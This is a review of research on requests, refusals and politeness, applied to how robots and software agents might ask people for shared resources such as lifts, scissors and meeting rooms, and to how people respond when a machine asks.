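So an agent has no general reason to avoid asking, but it should expect one exchange to set off others. When Jessica offers Sarah a biscuit, Sarah declines and three other people promptly ask for one. Similarly, a calendar agent that publicly lets one team keep a room after a special plea should expect more pleas soon. The effect can also be helpful, because someone who asks in front of others may get help from a person they didn't ask. When Megan asks to use Rachel's laptop charger and Rachel says the cord won't reach,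 Connor unplugs his own and holds it out.

### Entitlement and contingency

English speakers can ask for the same thing with "can you" or with "I wonder if you could". In *Contingency and action*, Curl and Drew (2008) concluded that the choice depended more on what callers knew or expected about the obstacles to getting what they asked for than on the setting. The usual explanation is that the longer form is more polite and suits strangers. Curl and Drew compared phone calls between family and friends with calls to doctors outside office hours. "Can you" was the most common form between family and friends, and "I wonder if" was the most common in calls to the doctor.

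Their explanation depends on two ideas, entitlement and contingency. Entitlement is how strongly the form of the request implies that the asker has a right to the thing. Contingency is how much awareness the asker shows of circumstances that may keep the other person from granting the request. Someone who says "can you pass me the butter" treats the request as reasonable and sees little to prevent it. Someone who says "I wonder if you could" allows that the answer may depend on things they don't know about.

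In the recordings used in *Contingency and Action*, every request built on "wonder" was in the present tense, although textbooks often give the polite form as "I was wondering if". The study's more important warning for anyone building an allocator is that the form of a request shows how strongly the speaker claims a right to help, which may have little to do with how badly they need it. One caller reported that an 83-year-old hadn't kept food or drink down for more than three days, yet didn't treat the problem as serious. A calendar agent that gave a room to whoever wrote most firmly would often give it to the wrong group.

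At the far end of the scale, people give commands instead of asking. Craven and Potter, in *Directives*, analysed 28 family meals in Britain and found that commands such as "hold it with two hands" don't allow for the child being unable or unwilling to comply. When a child resisted, the next version was usually stronger. One mother first asks her daughter Katherine whether she can move along a little, please. When Katherine objects, the mother tells her to move back, and finally tells her to move her leg while moving it for her. A parent has some standing to do this, but a delivery robot that rewords a refused request more firmly claims a stronger right than it did the first time, although nothing has happened to give it one.

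Kendrick suggests that even "can you" and "will you" differ slightly, with "will you" acknowledging more possible obstacles. At a family meal, Britney asks her mother "can you pass me the butter" when her mother has just put her plate down next to the butter and has her hands free. At the barbecue, a woman who wants a beer from across the table asks "will you hand me that" while someone is telling a story. Curl and Drew thought the difference between "would you" and "could you" was fairly minor, and Kendrick, with 14 examples of one form and nine of the other, agrees that the question needs more data.

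The form of a request also depends on whose project it serves. Rossi (2025), in *Systems of Social Action*, studied informal conversation in Italian and distinguished bilateral requests, which serve something the people are already doing together, from unilateral ones, which serve the speaker's own purposes. Speakers typically use a command for bilateral requests and a simple question for unilateral ones. "Bring me a knife!" is unremarkable among people cooking together. Delicate requests, where the speaker faces resistance, often take the form "puoi…?" ("can you…?").

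An agent that translates its requests word for word may give the wrong impression. In Curl and Drew's English calls, people used "can you" when they expected a request to be easy to grant, whereas the same words in Italian can show that the speaker expects difficulty. In Rossi's Italian recordings, age, gender and differences in power did not determine which form people used. This suggests that a robot should fit its requests to the situation rather than always speak humbly because it ranks below everybody. A robot that is helping resident B to wrap presents could reasonably say "pass me the scissors", but if it has come to fetch the scissors for resident A, it should ask.

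### Ownership and the right to decide

A person can be entitled to ask for something without being entitled to decide who gets it. The sociologists Melisa Stevanovic and Anssi Peräkylä call the right to decide deontic authority, and they distinguish the right to announce a decision from the right to propose one. Kendrick draws on their work to explain commands, which claim authority over what the other person does next.

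The calendar agent may have more information about the building's rooms than anyone who works there, but that doesn't give it the authority to move a meeting. Writing "your planning session is now on Thursday" announces a decision, while "could your planning session move to Thursday?" makes a proposal that the engineers can refuse.

An agent should word its requests and decisions to match its powers. An agent that wants a lift other people are also waiting for can only propose who uses it. An agent that has the authority to allocate a resource and has already decided should say so plainly. If it presents the decision as a question, people will discover that their answer made no difference and will have little reason to answer the next question.

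Children argue openly about who has a right to a toy. In *Gimme! Gimme! Gimme!*, Dixon (2015) analysed a play session among Aboriginal children in remote Central Australia, who got hold of toys mainly by saying "gimme" or by grabbing. Both methods assume that the other child will give the toy up. The children justified that assumption by claiming ownership, either directly or with words like "my", or by appealing to the rules of the game, which could entitle a child to a toy that belonged to somebody else.

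Adults make the same two kinds of claim, though they usually grab less. In the scissors case, the household owns the scissors, so ownership gives neither resident priority. Whether asking first counts for more than holding the scissors depends on the household's rules. The robot can't work out those rules from the scissors, and it shouldn't act as if A's instruction had decided who gets them.

### How people say no

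Conversation analysts call a refusal a dispreferred response, because people typically delay it, soften it and explain it. In a well-known example, Rose invites Bea over for coffee, and Bea declines without saying "no". She says that the invitation is awfully sweet of Rose, but she doesn't think she can make it this morning. She adds that she has an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

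Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, measured how regular this pattern is. They took 195 replies to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions from recorded phone calls, and timed each to the millisecond. People accepted in 123 cases and refused in 72. The researchers counted any reply without an acceptance as a refusal. One woman answered an invitation by telling her friend that she was a real sweetheart, and a man who suggested a call on Saturday was told "well, I'll probably call you Thursday". An agent that listened only for the word "no" would have missed both refusals.

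The first sound of a reply turned out to be quite informative.

| How the reply began | Chance that it was a refusal |
|---|---|
| With "well" | 78% |
| With "um" | 67% |
| With an audible breath in | 60% |
| With none of these | 21% |

Silence is harder to interpret. In these calls, the most common gap before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both acceptances and refusals, although many accounts say that refusals come after a pause. The two differed only when the gap was long. By Kendrick and Torreira's percentages, 29 replies began more than about 0.7 seconds after the other person stopped speaking. Of these, 18 were refusals, nine were acceptances with some reservation, and two were a plain yes.

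Shorter delays were a sign of reservations. People who took more than 0.3 seconds to answer were more likely to hedge, whether they accepted or refused. Typical hedged acceptances are "Yes, as far as I know" and a quiet "okay" followed by a mention of a lunch that day.

Listeners seem to hear reluctance in a long silence, even when the answer that follows is yes. Kendrick and Torreira describe experiments by Felicia Roberts and Alexander Francis, who played people scripted phone calls in which the speaker always agreed to a request, after a gap of between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds. Ratings of the speaker's willingness hardly changed for gaps up to 0.7 seconds, then fell between 0.7 and 0.8.

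People also respond to a silence by changing the question before the answer arrives. In one recording, someone asks whether a place has a good cook, hears nothing for 1.7 seconds, and then asks "nothing special?" The other person can now agree by saying "no". An agent can do the same. If the resident at the lift doesn't answer, the robot can ask "or are you in a hurry?", which lets the resident keep the lift by saying yes.

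Kendrick and Torreira found 18 flat refusals, which tended to come fastest of all, often before the other person had finished speaking. When Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit as "a small recompense" for a favour, Joy cuts in to say that, for goodness' sake, she doesn't want anything. Accepting might have suggested that she had done the favour for a reward. A robot that offers a resident a voucher for giving up the lift could get the same reaction, and would be wrong to conclude that the resident objects to waiting.

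People rarely refuse openly face to face. In Kendrick's 211 sequences, people did what was wanted 62% of the time, gave no response 13% of the time and refused 8.5% of the time. Some of those who didn't respond were unwilling to refuse aloud, and others hadn't heard. At a barbecue, Donna asks for a fork while two other people are talking over her. Nobody reacts until she says "no?" James then asks "what?" and passes her one.

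Silence is therefore a poor basis for any decision, especially a decision to take something. If a robot says "I'll take the lift unless you object", waits a second and rolls in, it is treating silence as consent, although silence in the phone calls usually came before a refusal or a reservation. The resident may also not have realised that the robot was speaking to them. People often prevent this by using a name. Nearly a fifth of the spoken requests in Kendrick's recordings included a name or another form of address, compared with about 2% of questions in an earlier study of English conversation. A robot seldom knows a stranger's name, but it can turn to face the person and wait for them to look up.

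A reply that begins with "well…" is just as unsafe to count as a yes, although about one in five such replies was an acceptance, often a grudging one. In one call, Emma offers to come and help Margy with some bookkeeping after lunch. Margy waits a full second before saying "well… okay". Although Margy has accepted, Emma hears the reluctance and immediately asks whether it has to be done now. An agent should also ask a follow-up question whenever the reply is slow or hedged.

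People also give answers between yes and no. James is peeling carrots when Alison asks him to put them down and help her, and he tells her to hold on while he finishes the last piece. In a shared kitchen, a housemate waiting for the microwave tells another that he can have an onion and points him to the room where it is. James and the housemate both agree to the request but keep doing what they were doing. For an agent that needs something soon but not immediately, "in a minute" may be the most useful answer it can get, provided it remembers to wait.

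### The scissors, move by move

One exchange can combine these habits. Resident A, in the hall with a half-opened parcel, has asked the household robot for scissors. Resident B is at the kitchen table, wrapping presents with the only pair. As in Kim and colleagues' test, the robot should neither grab the scissors nor wait forever.

The robot first shows that it needs the scissors. It comes into the kitchen where B can see it, opens the drawer where they're usually kept, and turns towards the table. B may look up and say "oh, do you need these?", and the robot can then accept the offer without having to ask. It shouldn't wait long for an offer, since B may be concentrating on the wrapping and a robot standing by an open drawer may just look broken.

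B doesn't look up, so the robot asks. It waits until B has finished a cut and says, "There's a parcel to open in the hall. Could I borrow the scissors for two minutes?" In Kendrick's recordings, only 13% of spoken requests came with a reason, mostly because everyone could already see the problem. B can't see the parcel, so a reason is worth including here. The rest of the wording follows that of the man who wanted an onion. He asked whether anyone had "a spare onion I can borrow", and when nobody answered at once, he reduced it to half an onion. "Spare" gave his housemates an easy way to refuse, and "borrow" made the request sound smaller, although he was unlikely to return the onion. The robot can return the scissors, and it names a time so that B knows how much it is asking for.

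B is silent for about a second and then says, "Well… I've still got three of these to do." The delay, the "well" and the explanation all suggest a refusal, though B never says "no". The robot keeps its arm where it is. It has also learned from the reply, and couldn't have learned by watching, that B needs the scissors for several more cuts, with gaps in between while B folds and tapes.

So the robot proposes an order of use: "Would it work if you cut the paper for the next one, and I bring them back while you're taping it?" This deals with the difficulty B raised, which repeating the first request more firmly would not. It also leaves the decision with B, who is using the scissors. B might well have a better idea, such as using a knife from the other drawer. When a group at the barbecue couldn't find a knife, somebody offered a pen, which was good enough for the job.

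B promptly says "yeah, okay, after this one" in an ordinary voice. B's agreement includes a condition, so the robot tells A that the scissors will be a minute or so, and waits. If B had said "okay" slowly and with a sigh, the robot should have asked whether later would be better, as Emma did. If B had said no, the robot should have told A and let the two residents sort it out.

B finishes the cut and holds out the scissors. The robot takes them to A, waits while A opens the parcel, and brings them back within the two minutes without B having to ask. If A wants to keep them for a second parcel, the robot has to ask B first, because B agreed to two minutes and one parcel. It is easy to leave the return out of a program written to get A some scissors, but B's agreement depended on it. If the robot forgets, people will be much less likely to believe it the next time it asks to borrow something.

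### What a machine is entitled to ask

All the recordings are of people talking to people, and most of the measurements come from English. Kendrick and Torreira's timings are from phone calls, where nobody could see the other person's face or hands. A robot programmed to treat 0.7 seconds of silence as reluctance could misread a resident, who may take longer than that just to realise that the machine has spoken. And if the robot needs two seconds to work out a reply, a resident who has offered it the lift may hear the pause as reluctance.

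Entitlement is a harder problem because more precise timing wouldn't solve it. When Graham asks for the matches, he relies on an understanding among friends that anyone may ask for a light and that he would do the same for them. Kendrick and Drew link such small favours to a wider pattern of cooperation in which people give and receive help. A delivery robot can wait for a resident, but it has no use for a favour in return. Its claim to ask may be stronger if the resident thinks of the customer upstairs, a neighbour who might hold the door another day, and weaker if the resident thinks of the delivery company, which saves money each time somebody steps aside.

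The same words can imply different rights, depending on whom the resident thinks the robot is speaking for. "Can I take this lift?" is a modest request from a neighbour with a hot meal. From a company's robot that asks forty people a day, it may sound like a claim on the building, and nobody has yet settled whether the robot is entitled to make that claim.

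## Choosing the words: politeness theory and its tests

An agent that has decided to ask still has to choose its words. "Give me the scissors", "could I borrow the scissors?" and "there's a parcel in the hall that won't open" may all get the scissors, but people hear them very differently. The best-known explanation is politeness theory. Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, studied English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico, and found that speakers of these unrelated languages soften their words in strikingly similar ways. They attributed this to a single motive, people's care for one another's face. The study came out again as a book, *Politeness* (1987), and researchers who try to make robots polite use its theory more than any other.

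### Face and five ways to ask

Face is the public self-image that people want others to respect, as in "saving face" and "losing face". The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and Brown and Levinson divided it in two. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish to be left unimpeded. The labels don't mean good and bad. A request threatens the listener's negative face because it presses them to do something they hadn't planned. Criticism threatens the listener's positive face because it suggests that the speaker thinks badly of them. Brown and Levinson call these face-threatening acts. A request also puts the speaker's own face at risk, since being turned down can be embarrassing.

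The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a handout for language teachers, presents the speaker's options as a series of choices. The first is whether to speak at all. Someone who speaks can make the request unmistakable ("on record") or drop a hint that they could later disown ("off record"). An on-record request can be bald, or it can include something to offset the threat. Positive politeness does this by treating the listener as a friend or ally. Negative politeness does it by apologising, hedging and leaving room to refuse.

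| Strategy | Robot at the lift | Robot that needs the scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, on record | "Let me take this lift." | "Give me the scissors." |
| Positive politeness | "Hello, neighbour! Shall we get this dinner upstairs while it's hot?" | "That wrapping looks great. Shall we share the scissors?" |
| Negative politeness | "Sorry to trouble you. Could I possibly take this lift? I can wait if not." | "Sorry to interrupt. Could I borrow the scissors for two minutes?" |
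| Off record | "This soup is getting cold." | "There's a parcel in the hall that won't open." |
| Say nothing | Waits for the next lift | Waits until resident B puts them down |

### How much a request weighs

Speakers move down this table as the threat grows. Lumer and Buschmeier (2022), in *Perception of Power and Distance in Human-Human and Human-Robot Role-Based Relations*, quote the formula that Brown and Levinson used for the size of the threat:

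*W* = *D*(S,H) + *P*(H,S) + *R*

*W* is the weight of the request. *D* is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, *P* is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and *R* is how much of an imposition the request is in that culture and situation.

Suppose each term runs from 1 to 5. The household robot knows resident B well (*D* = 1), B can give it orders (*P* = 4), and two minutes with the scissors is a small favour (*R* = 1), so the request weighs 6. At the lift, the delivery robot is asking a stranger (*D* = 5) who has perhaps moderate power over a robot that isn't theirs (*P* = 3), and a 30-second wait is a slightly bigger favour (*R* = 2), so the request weighs 10. The delivery robot should therefore apologise more than the household robot, or consider not asking. If the household robot wanted the scissors for the whole afternoon, *R* might rise to 4 and the total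 to 9, and "could I borrow the scissors?" would start to sound a little casual.

The formula only ranks requests. It has no natural units and doesn't set the score at which a speaker should switch from friendliness to apology. Because it adds its terms, it also implies that a large favour from a friend and a small one from a stranger can call for the same strategy, although people may well phrase the two differently. It has no separate term for contingency, which Curl and Drew found to matter a great deal in the phone calls they studied. For example, a resident with a broken ankle and one with a newspaper would lose the same 30 seconds, but the resident with the broken ankle may need to sit down soon.

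An agent that calculates the value of asking should count *W* against it. A question that takes three seconds may still have a large *W* if it puts a stranger in an awkward position.

### Three objections

The first dispute is over how widely the theory applies. Gu and Mao, writing about Chinese, and Wierzbicka, writing about Polish, argued that the division into positive and negative face doesn't fit those societies. The linguist Sachiko Ide objected that much politeness is discernment, her term for following convention rather than choosing a strategy. German, for example, requires speakers to choose between "Sie" and "du", and someone who calls a stranger "Sie" is following convention without weighing up a threat to face. The usual reply is that people use both strategy and convention. This seems right for a robot in a German lobby, which has to get "Sie" right before it calculates how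 to negotiate for the lift.

Locher and Watts (2005) went further and argued that analysts shouldn't predict what is polite. They see politeness as a judgement that the people in a conversation make and sometimes dispute, and they consider much behaviour merely appropriate, neither polite nor rude. Most residents would probably put "could I take this lift?" in that category. Dimitrova-Galaczi suggests in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that separating the everyday notion of politeness from the theoretical one would resolve part of the disagreement. Brown and Levinson describe how a request affects the listener's freedom, which is a separate matter from whether the listener would call it polite. A designer has to make some prediction because the robot needs a sentence to say, but should treat the formula as a first guess and find out how listeners react.

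For machines, the most important objection to Brown and Levinson's theory concerns hints. They rank a hint as safer for face than an apology, but a hint can fail because nobody recognises it as a request. The linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka and her colleagues defined politeness in requests as a balance between being clear and not being coercive. By that definition, a very obscure request would be less polite, even if it spares the listener's face. Brown and Levinson could reply that a hint has to be obscure to leave the listener free to ignore it. That obscurity does little harm among friends, but a stranger who hears a delivery robot say that its soup is getting cold may reasonably conclude that the robot is malfunctioning.

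Helen Spencer-Oatey's theory of rapport distinguishes threats to people's face, to their rights and to their goals. This distinction shows a limit of all five strategies. If the resident was first in line, even a well-worded request asks them to give up a turn they were owed.

### When the speaker is a machine

Bar-Or and colleagues question whether "face" makes sense when one party is a computer. They prefer to judge software by whether it is informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and by three rules from the linguist Robin Lakoff: don't impose, give options, be friendly. Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues reply that this objection may be fair for websites, but that face suits social robots better (*The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, 2024).

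A robot's request can still threaten the face of the resident at the lift, but the robot has no face to lose if the resident refuses. A hint from a robot therefore lacks one of the two advantages of hinting, which is protecting the speaker from an open rebuff. The company behind the robot does have a public image, but protecting that image with a hint the robot can later disown isn't honest.

*R* hardly changes when a machine makes the request, because 30 seconds is the same amount of time whoever asks for it. The effect on *D* and *P* is less obvious, and Lumer and Buschmeier measured it. They showed German speakers online descriptions of pairs, such as a ten-year-old girl and the robot she grew up with, and asked how close the two were and how much authority the first had over the second. Forty-four people rated pairs that included a robot, and another 44 rated pairs of humans. Overall,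 participants rated people as having more power over a robot than over a human in the same role, and as being less close to the robot. For instance, they rated a long-standing robot colleague as more distant and more subordinate than a long-standing human one.

Ratings also varied by place. Robots at home were the closest to their users, and people had fairly high power over robots at home and at work. In public, distance was greatest and the person's power was lowest, much as with humans in the same jobs. In the formula, the weight of a household robot's request therefore comes mainly from *P*, and the weight of a public robot's request mainly from *D*.

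The reversal may have more to do with gatekeepers than with public places, though. The two public robots were a parking inspector and a controller at a restaurant entrance, and both jobs consist of telling people what they may not do. A delivery robot in a lobby has no such authority, so the finding doesn't show that residents see themselves as having little power over a robot at the lift. The researchers also found no significant differences between robot roles within the same place, so the contrast between places rests on comparing median scores. Finally, the participants rated fictional pairs as outside observers.

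For *Should robots be polite?* (2023), the same two researchers interviewed 17 German speakers, most of them students. Halfway through, the researchers revealed a Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, and turned the conversation from people to robots. The interviewees described two kinds of politeness in people. One adapts to the listener, through attention, indirectness or a white lie. The other follows rules, such as saying "thank you" or using "Sie". They expected almost only the second kind from the robot, and always "at a constant level", as one of them put it, because it has no feelings and no bad days.

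Sixteen of the 17 also said that a programmer or company really controlled the robot's manners. People may therefore recognize a delivery robot's apology as company policy. Expectations were looser at home, where nine interviewees thought owners should be able to adjust how the robot talks. One wanted no special politeness from a home robot they had bought to do a job.

These expectations may not last. Fifteen of the interviewees talked to the Furhat afterwards, and of the 11 who gave a clear answer, five said their views had changed. The interviews also took place in 2022, when machines were much worse at conversation than they are now.

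### How people talk to a robot arm

The way people word their own requests to a machine can also show where they place it socially. Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026), in *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, had 13 German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf. Seven worked with a robot arm that seemed to talk and move by itself but was controlled by hidden researchers, and the other six worked with a person. The researchers classified everything the participants said to get their partner to do or tell them something, which came to 327 utterances to the robot and 72 to a human.

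Direct instructions such as "let go" made up 63% of what people said to the robot and 21% of what they said to a human partner. For questions such as "is everything okay?", the shares were 20% and 56%. The most telling difference was the use of a clipped German command form, found in recipes and on signs, that corresponds roughly to "release now". Participants used it 47 times with the robot and never with a human. The formula predicts this directness toward a listener with little power over the speaker.

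Coelho and colleagues also counted words that soften a request, such as "maybe" or "quickly". They found about 7 per 100 requests to the robot and 19 per 100 to a human, which fits the rest of the results. The raw count was slightly higher with the robot, 24 against 14, because people gave it far more instructions. All seven uses of "please" were to the robot, but at the same rate the 72 utterances to humans would have contained only one or two, so finding none is unsurprising.

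With so few people, one terse participant could change these figures a lot. The robot also said little and needed frequent steering, which encourages short commands regardless of its social rank.

Even so, a robot shouldn't be terse in return. In Kaptelinin and colleagues' study, 24 students watched a waiter robot serve a customer played by a researcher. The robot and the customer were each either polite or rude. The students generally disliked the rude robot, but found its behaviour fairer and easier to justify when the customer had been rude first. People may give a machine curt orders and still expect it to be polite. The students were judging as onlookers, and a robot in a lift lobby usually has many onlookers too.

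### Experiments on wording

In the closest tests of the theory, robots ask for help, and nobody else wants what they are asking for. According to Kaptelinin and colleagues, *Help Me Please* (Srinivasan and Takayama, 2016) found that positive politeness worked best. A friendly appeal did better than an apologetic one, even though the theory ranks apology as better protection against a serious threat. This makes sense if a request for help is so small that a long apology makes it seem bigger. Helping a stuck robot takes some effort, but nobody loses a turn, so we shouldn't assume the result applies to the lift.

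Refusals seem to work differently. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) asked 31 people to play Riley, who makes improper requests of a team robot while a colleague, Sam, is out of the room. Riley asks the robot to hand over the code Sam needs to get paid, to take five minutes off the team's time, to agree that Sam is unqualified, and to play a joke on Sam by pretending not to recognise him or her. The robot answered each request in four ways, and participants rated each answer on seven-point scales.

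| The robot's answer | Harshness | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald: the request is wrong and unacceptable | 4.95 | 5.32 | 5.11 |
| Positive politeness: calls Riley "friend" and teases | 3.27 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Negative politeness: apologises and cites a duty to the team | 2.19 | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Off record: "What a thing to say" | 2.93 | 3.65 | 4.62 |

In politeness theory, the hint is the gentlest of the four answers, but participants found the formal apology gentler. They also found the apology the most appropriate answer and expected it to work nearly as well as a flat "no". The hint was the least effective. Mott and colleagues conclude that robots should choose between the flat "no" and the formal apology depending on how serious the matter is, and avoid the other two answers.

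That advice is sound on hints but weaker on friendliness, because the experiment's "friendly" line asked Riley, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?", which is closer to sarcasm. A warmer sentence might have scored better. The experiment therefore doesn't really contradict Srinivasan and Takayama, because a friendly tone can suit a request for help and still annoy people when it covers up a reprimand.

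Older listeners may be less likely to notice small differences in politeness. Coelho and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which 30 students and 20 older adults interacted with a robot at three levels of politeness based on Lakoff's rules. The older adults had trouble telling the levels apart but still preferred the politest. Across both groups, politeness raised enjoyment, satisfaction and trust. The older adults may have been responding to something that came with the politeness, such as more explanation or more choice. A designer would want to know which before adding more apologies.

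### Politeness in the decision itself

In most of these studies, the robot first decides what it wants, then how to say it. Jeong and Hoffman (2020), in *Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making*, designed an agent that considers face when deciding what to propose. A person and a simulated robot arm have to agree on the five most important of eight items for surviving in a desert, and rank them. They take turns moving items up and down a shared list. The robot scores each possible move as (*C* − *D*) × *F*. *C* is the number of item pairs that the new list would put in the robot's preferred order, *D* (which earlier meant social distance) is how far the new list would still be from the robot's own, and *F* represents tact.

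*F* is normally 1. It is 2 if the move puts an item where both parties had ranked it from the start. It is 0 if the move undoes something the person has just done or repeats a move the robot has already tried. Suppose the robot puts the knife first and the person moves it to third. The robot can't move it back to first, so it may try second, which looks like a compromise although nobody programmed the robot to compromise. It would also phrase the proposal as a question: "Could we make the knife more important?"

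The scoring is flawed because *C* − *D* can be negative while the list is still far from what the robot prefers. If it is −3 for every available move, a tactful move scores −6, an ordinary one −3, and a tactless one 0, so the robot picks the tactless one. Ruling out tactless moves before scoring the rest would fix this. Jeong and Hoffman describe a plan for testing the agent with people but report no results, so it is still unknown whether such tact builds trust.

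The rule against repeating a rejected move would still be useful elsewhere. If the six engineers have turned down Thursday, a calendar agent that asks about Thursday again, more politely, has changed only its wording. It could propose Wednesday or a smaller room instead. But an agent that always avoids disagreement may drop a point that matters, and in a real desert the person might be better off with a robot that insisted on the water.

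### Courtesy without words

Some robots can't speak, and some places are too noisy for speech. Kaiser, Glatte and Lauckner, in *How to Make Nonhumanoid Mobile Robots More Likable*, tested whether a wheeled box about a metre high could be courteous through movement alone. Twenty-nine employees of Bosch, which built the robot, walked towards a narrow gap at the same time as the robot, either side by side with it or from the opposite end. The robot either drove on without yielding, stopped short of the gap for five seconds, or moved aside and then stopped. Each person tried all six combinations of direction and behaviour.

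People liked the robot much better when it gave way. On a standardised scale of appreciation, its average ratings were −1.15 when it drove on, 0.54 when it stopped and 0.61 when it also moved aside. The last two figures don't differ significantly, so anyone looking only at the questionnaire would have thought that moving aside was wasted effort.

The videos showed otherwise. Two raters noted whether each person hesitated, for example by slowing down or checking the robot again. People hesitated in 33 of 58 trials when the robot drove on and 28 of 56 when it only stopped, which is no real improvement. When it also moved aside, they hesitated in only 12 of 58. Moving out of the path makes it clear that the robot is giving way, whereas a robot that only stops in front of a doorway might be about to start again.

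Kaiser and colleagues leave to later research whether people liked the courtesy or just the predictability. The participants had also been told that the robot would never hit them, which a visitor to a hospital corridor wouldn't know. Even so, if a robot has already decided to let the resident have the lift, backing away from the door is probably better than anything it could say.

### Where clarity should come first

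In an emergency, a robot should be blunt. Brown and Levinson treat urgency as a reason for bald speech, because people don't resent "watch out!" from someone trying to save them. A robot that responds to a fire by saying "I'm sorry to bother you, but would you mind not using this lift?" suggests that the matter can wait.

Coelho and colleagues summarise a study by Lee and colleagues of a talking driving assistant that gave instructions either plainly or politely. Politeness improved the experience when everything worked, but when something failed, drivers found that too much of it got in the way. A robot stuck across a lift door should say "I'm stuck. Please press the red button", and apologise once the door can close.

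Hints are rarely worth using on strangers. A robot can mention its cold soup if it doesn't mind getting no answer, but if it needs the lift, it should ask for it. Refusals should be just as plain. If the senior manager tells the calendar agent to record that the engineers cancelled their own booking, the agent can apologise, but it also has to say "I can't do that".

An ordinary request needs to keep its terms when it is softened. "Could I maybe grab those for a bit?" is gentler than "could I borrow the scissors for two minutes?", but it drops the time limit and the promise to return them. The robot can say one "sorry" or "please", then state what it wants, for how long and for whom. This matches the plain, rule-following manners that the interviewees in Bielefeld expected of a machine, and B can answer without putting down the tape.

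## Whether people give way to a machine that asks

People may like a machine and still refuse to give up their turn to it. Much of the evidence on such conflicts comes from Franziska Babel and her colleagues at the universities of Ulm and Linköping, who have studied how people react at an imagined railway station, in a virtual kitchen and at a filmed lift. They reused many of the same wordings and questionnaires, so the experiments are easy to compare, but any weakness in the shared method affects them all.

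### Fifteen ways to clear a path

For their 2021 experiments, Babel and colleagues drew on research into negotiation, persuasion and politeness to write fifteen ways for a cleaner to get someone to move. The cleaner was either a human or one of three robots. Sixty-one people, most of them students, imagined standing in the cleaner's path while putting luggage into a station locker. Another 93 imagined preparing food in their kitchen 15 minutes before a party, when the floor needed vacuuming. Each participant judged five of the approaches.

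The gentle approaches included "Would you please clear the way for me?", an apology, and a reminder that travellers would get a clean station. The harsh ones included "Step aside!", an order repeated three times, a threat to call security, and driving forward until the robot touched the luggage. The harsh approaches cleared the way less often than the gentle ones in both places, although the team had expected them to work because such tactics can win concessions when people bargain with each other.

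Two of the station approaches used other people's attention. When the robot promised thanks that people nearby would notice, 86% of participants said they would move, compared with 41% when it got louder so that people nearby would notice who was in the way. In the kitchen, "Thank you for leaving the kitchen", which thanks people for something they haven't agreed to do, persuaded only 26%, no more than the harsh approaches.

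People in both places found no approach more acceptable than a cleaner that waited. But explanations and polite requests were about as acceptable and got more people to move, which is a fairly good argument for asking.

Threats and repeated orders frightened people most in both places. In the kitchen, about a third of people refused to move at all for a command or a threat, and nine said they would switch the robot off if it behaved harshly. Babel and colleagues interpret these refusals as reactance. The questionnaires asked about fear rather than anger, but this interpretation is more plausible because people who only wanted to finish the food first could have chosen a different answer for that.

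At the station, people found an appeal, an apology and even a threat more acceptable from a human cleaner than from the robots. In the kitchen, participants imagined either someone they lived with or a domestic help. They found jokes and requests for sympathy acceptable only from the household member, and judged the domestic help much as they judged the robots. A cleaner's standing in the home may therefore matter more than whether the cleaner is human, though only about 32 people rated each kitchen approach.

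The robot's apparent power was linked to opposite responses in the two places. Participants rated on a five-point scale who had been in control. When the robot was harsh at the station, each extra point toward the robot was associated with four times the odds of a more compliant answer. In the kitchen, each extra point was associated with about a quarter of the odds of a more compliant answer, even when the robot was polite. The station result may be partly circular, since someone who has just decided to step aside will naturally say that the robot got its way. That can't explain the kitchen result, which runs in the opposite direction and fits the team's prediction that owners would resist a robot's orders at home.

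### The lift experiment

In the 2024 lift experiment, Babel and colleagues varied both how the robot asked and what people expected of it. The 335 participants, whose average age was 42, watched the scene on video from the resident's viewpoint and imagined being short of time. The robot was a computer-generated humanoid about 1.6 metres tall, carrying a delivery bag. Everyone first saw both possible outcomes and sat through the 30-second wait for letting the robot go first.

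Some participants then read that the robot would give priority to humans. Others read that it would not always do so and that its programming made it "behave in a dominant manner". When the robot was about to ask for the lift, people who had read that it was dominant estimated a 75% chance on average that it would go first, compared with 30% among the others.

In the next round, the robot drove up to the lift, turned towards the participant and said nothing. Participants chose whether to let it go first, then saw it take the lift or wait, depending on their group. The following round was the same except that the robot spoke. It said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and in both cases added that it urgently had to deliver the food before it got cold. Participants again chose before seeing what it did.

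| What people expected | Request | What the robot did | Would yield without a request | Would yield after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot may go first | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| Robot may go first | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |
| Robot will wait | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| Robot will wait | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| Robot will wait | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% |
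| Robot will wait | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |

Every group became more willing to yield once the robot spoke, and the increase was significant in all but the group that heard a command from a robot that then waited. Every request came with a reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of hearing that the food was getting cold. A designer may not need to separate them, since a robot can easily give a reason whenever it asks. The spoken round also always came after the silent one, so some people may have yielded more readily because they had already been through the scene once. The increase therefore can't be attributed solely to asking politely.

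The most successful robot was one that people expected to be dominant and that then asked politely; 83% of people yielded to it. Babel and colleagues infer that expectations may matter more than wording, and that robots might become more effective if people stopped expecting them to be submissive. The 83% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it was not significantly higher than the 68% for the polite robot that people expected to wait. Nearly half of the people in the 83% group would also have yielded before the robot said anything. Asking added 35 percentage points for the robot expected to be dominant and 30 for the one expected to wait, so it helped both about equally.

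Another possible explanation for the 83% is that some of these participants let the robot go first because refusing seemed pointless. They had read that it might not give way, and in the silent round they had watched it take the lift whatever they chose.

Politeness may have increased compliance, even though none of the three comparisons between an appeal and a command was statistically significant. The appeal did better by 18 percentage points in two comparisons, both of which narrowly missed significance, and by 6 in the third. On average, 71% of people would have yielded to an appeal and 57% to a command. With only about 110 people in each comparison, the experiment was probably too small to settle the question.

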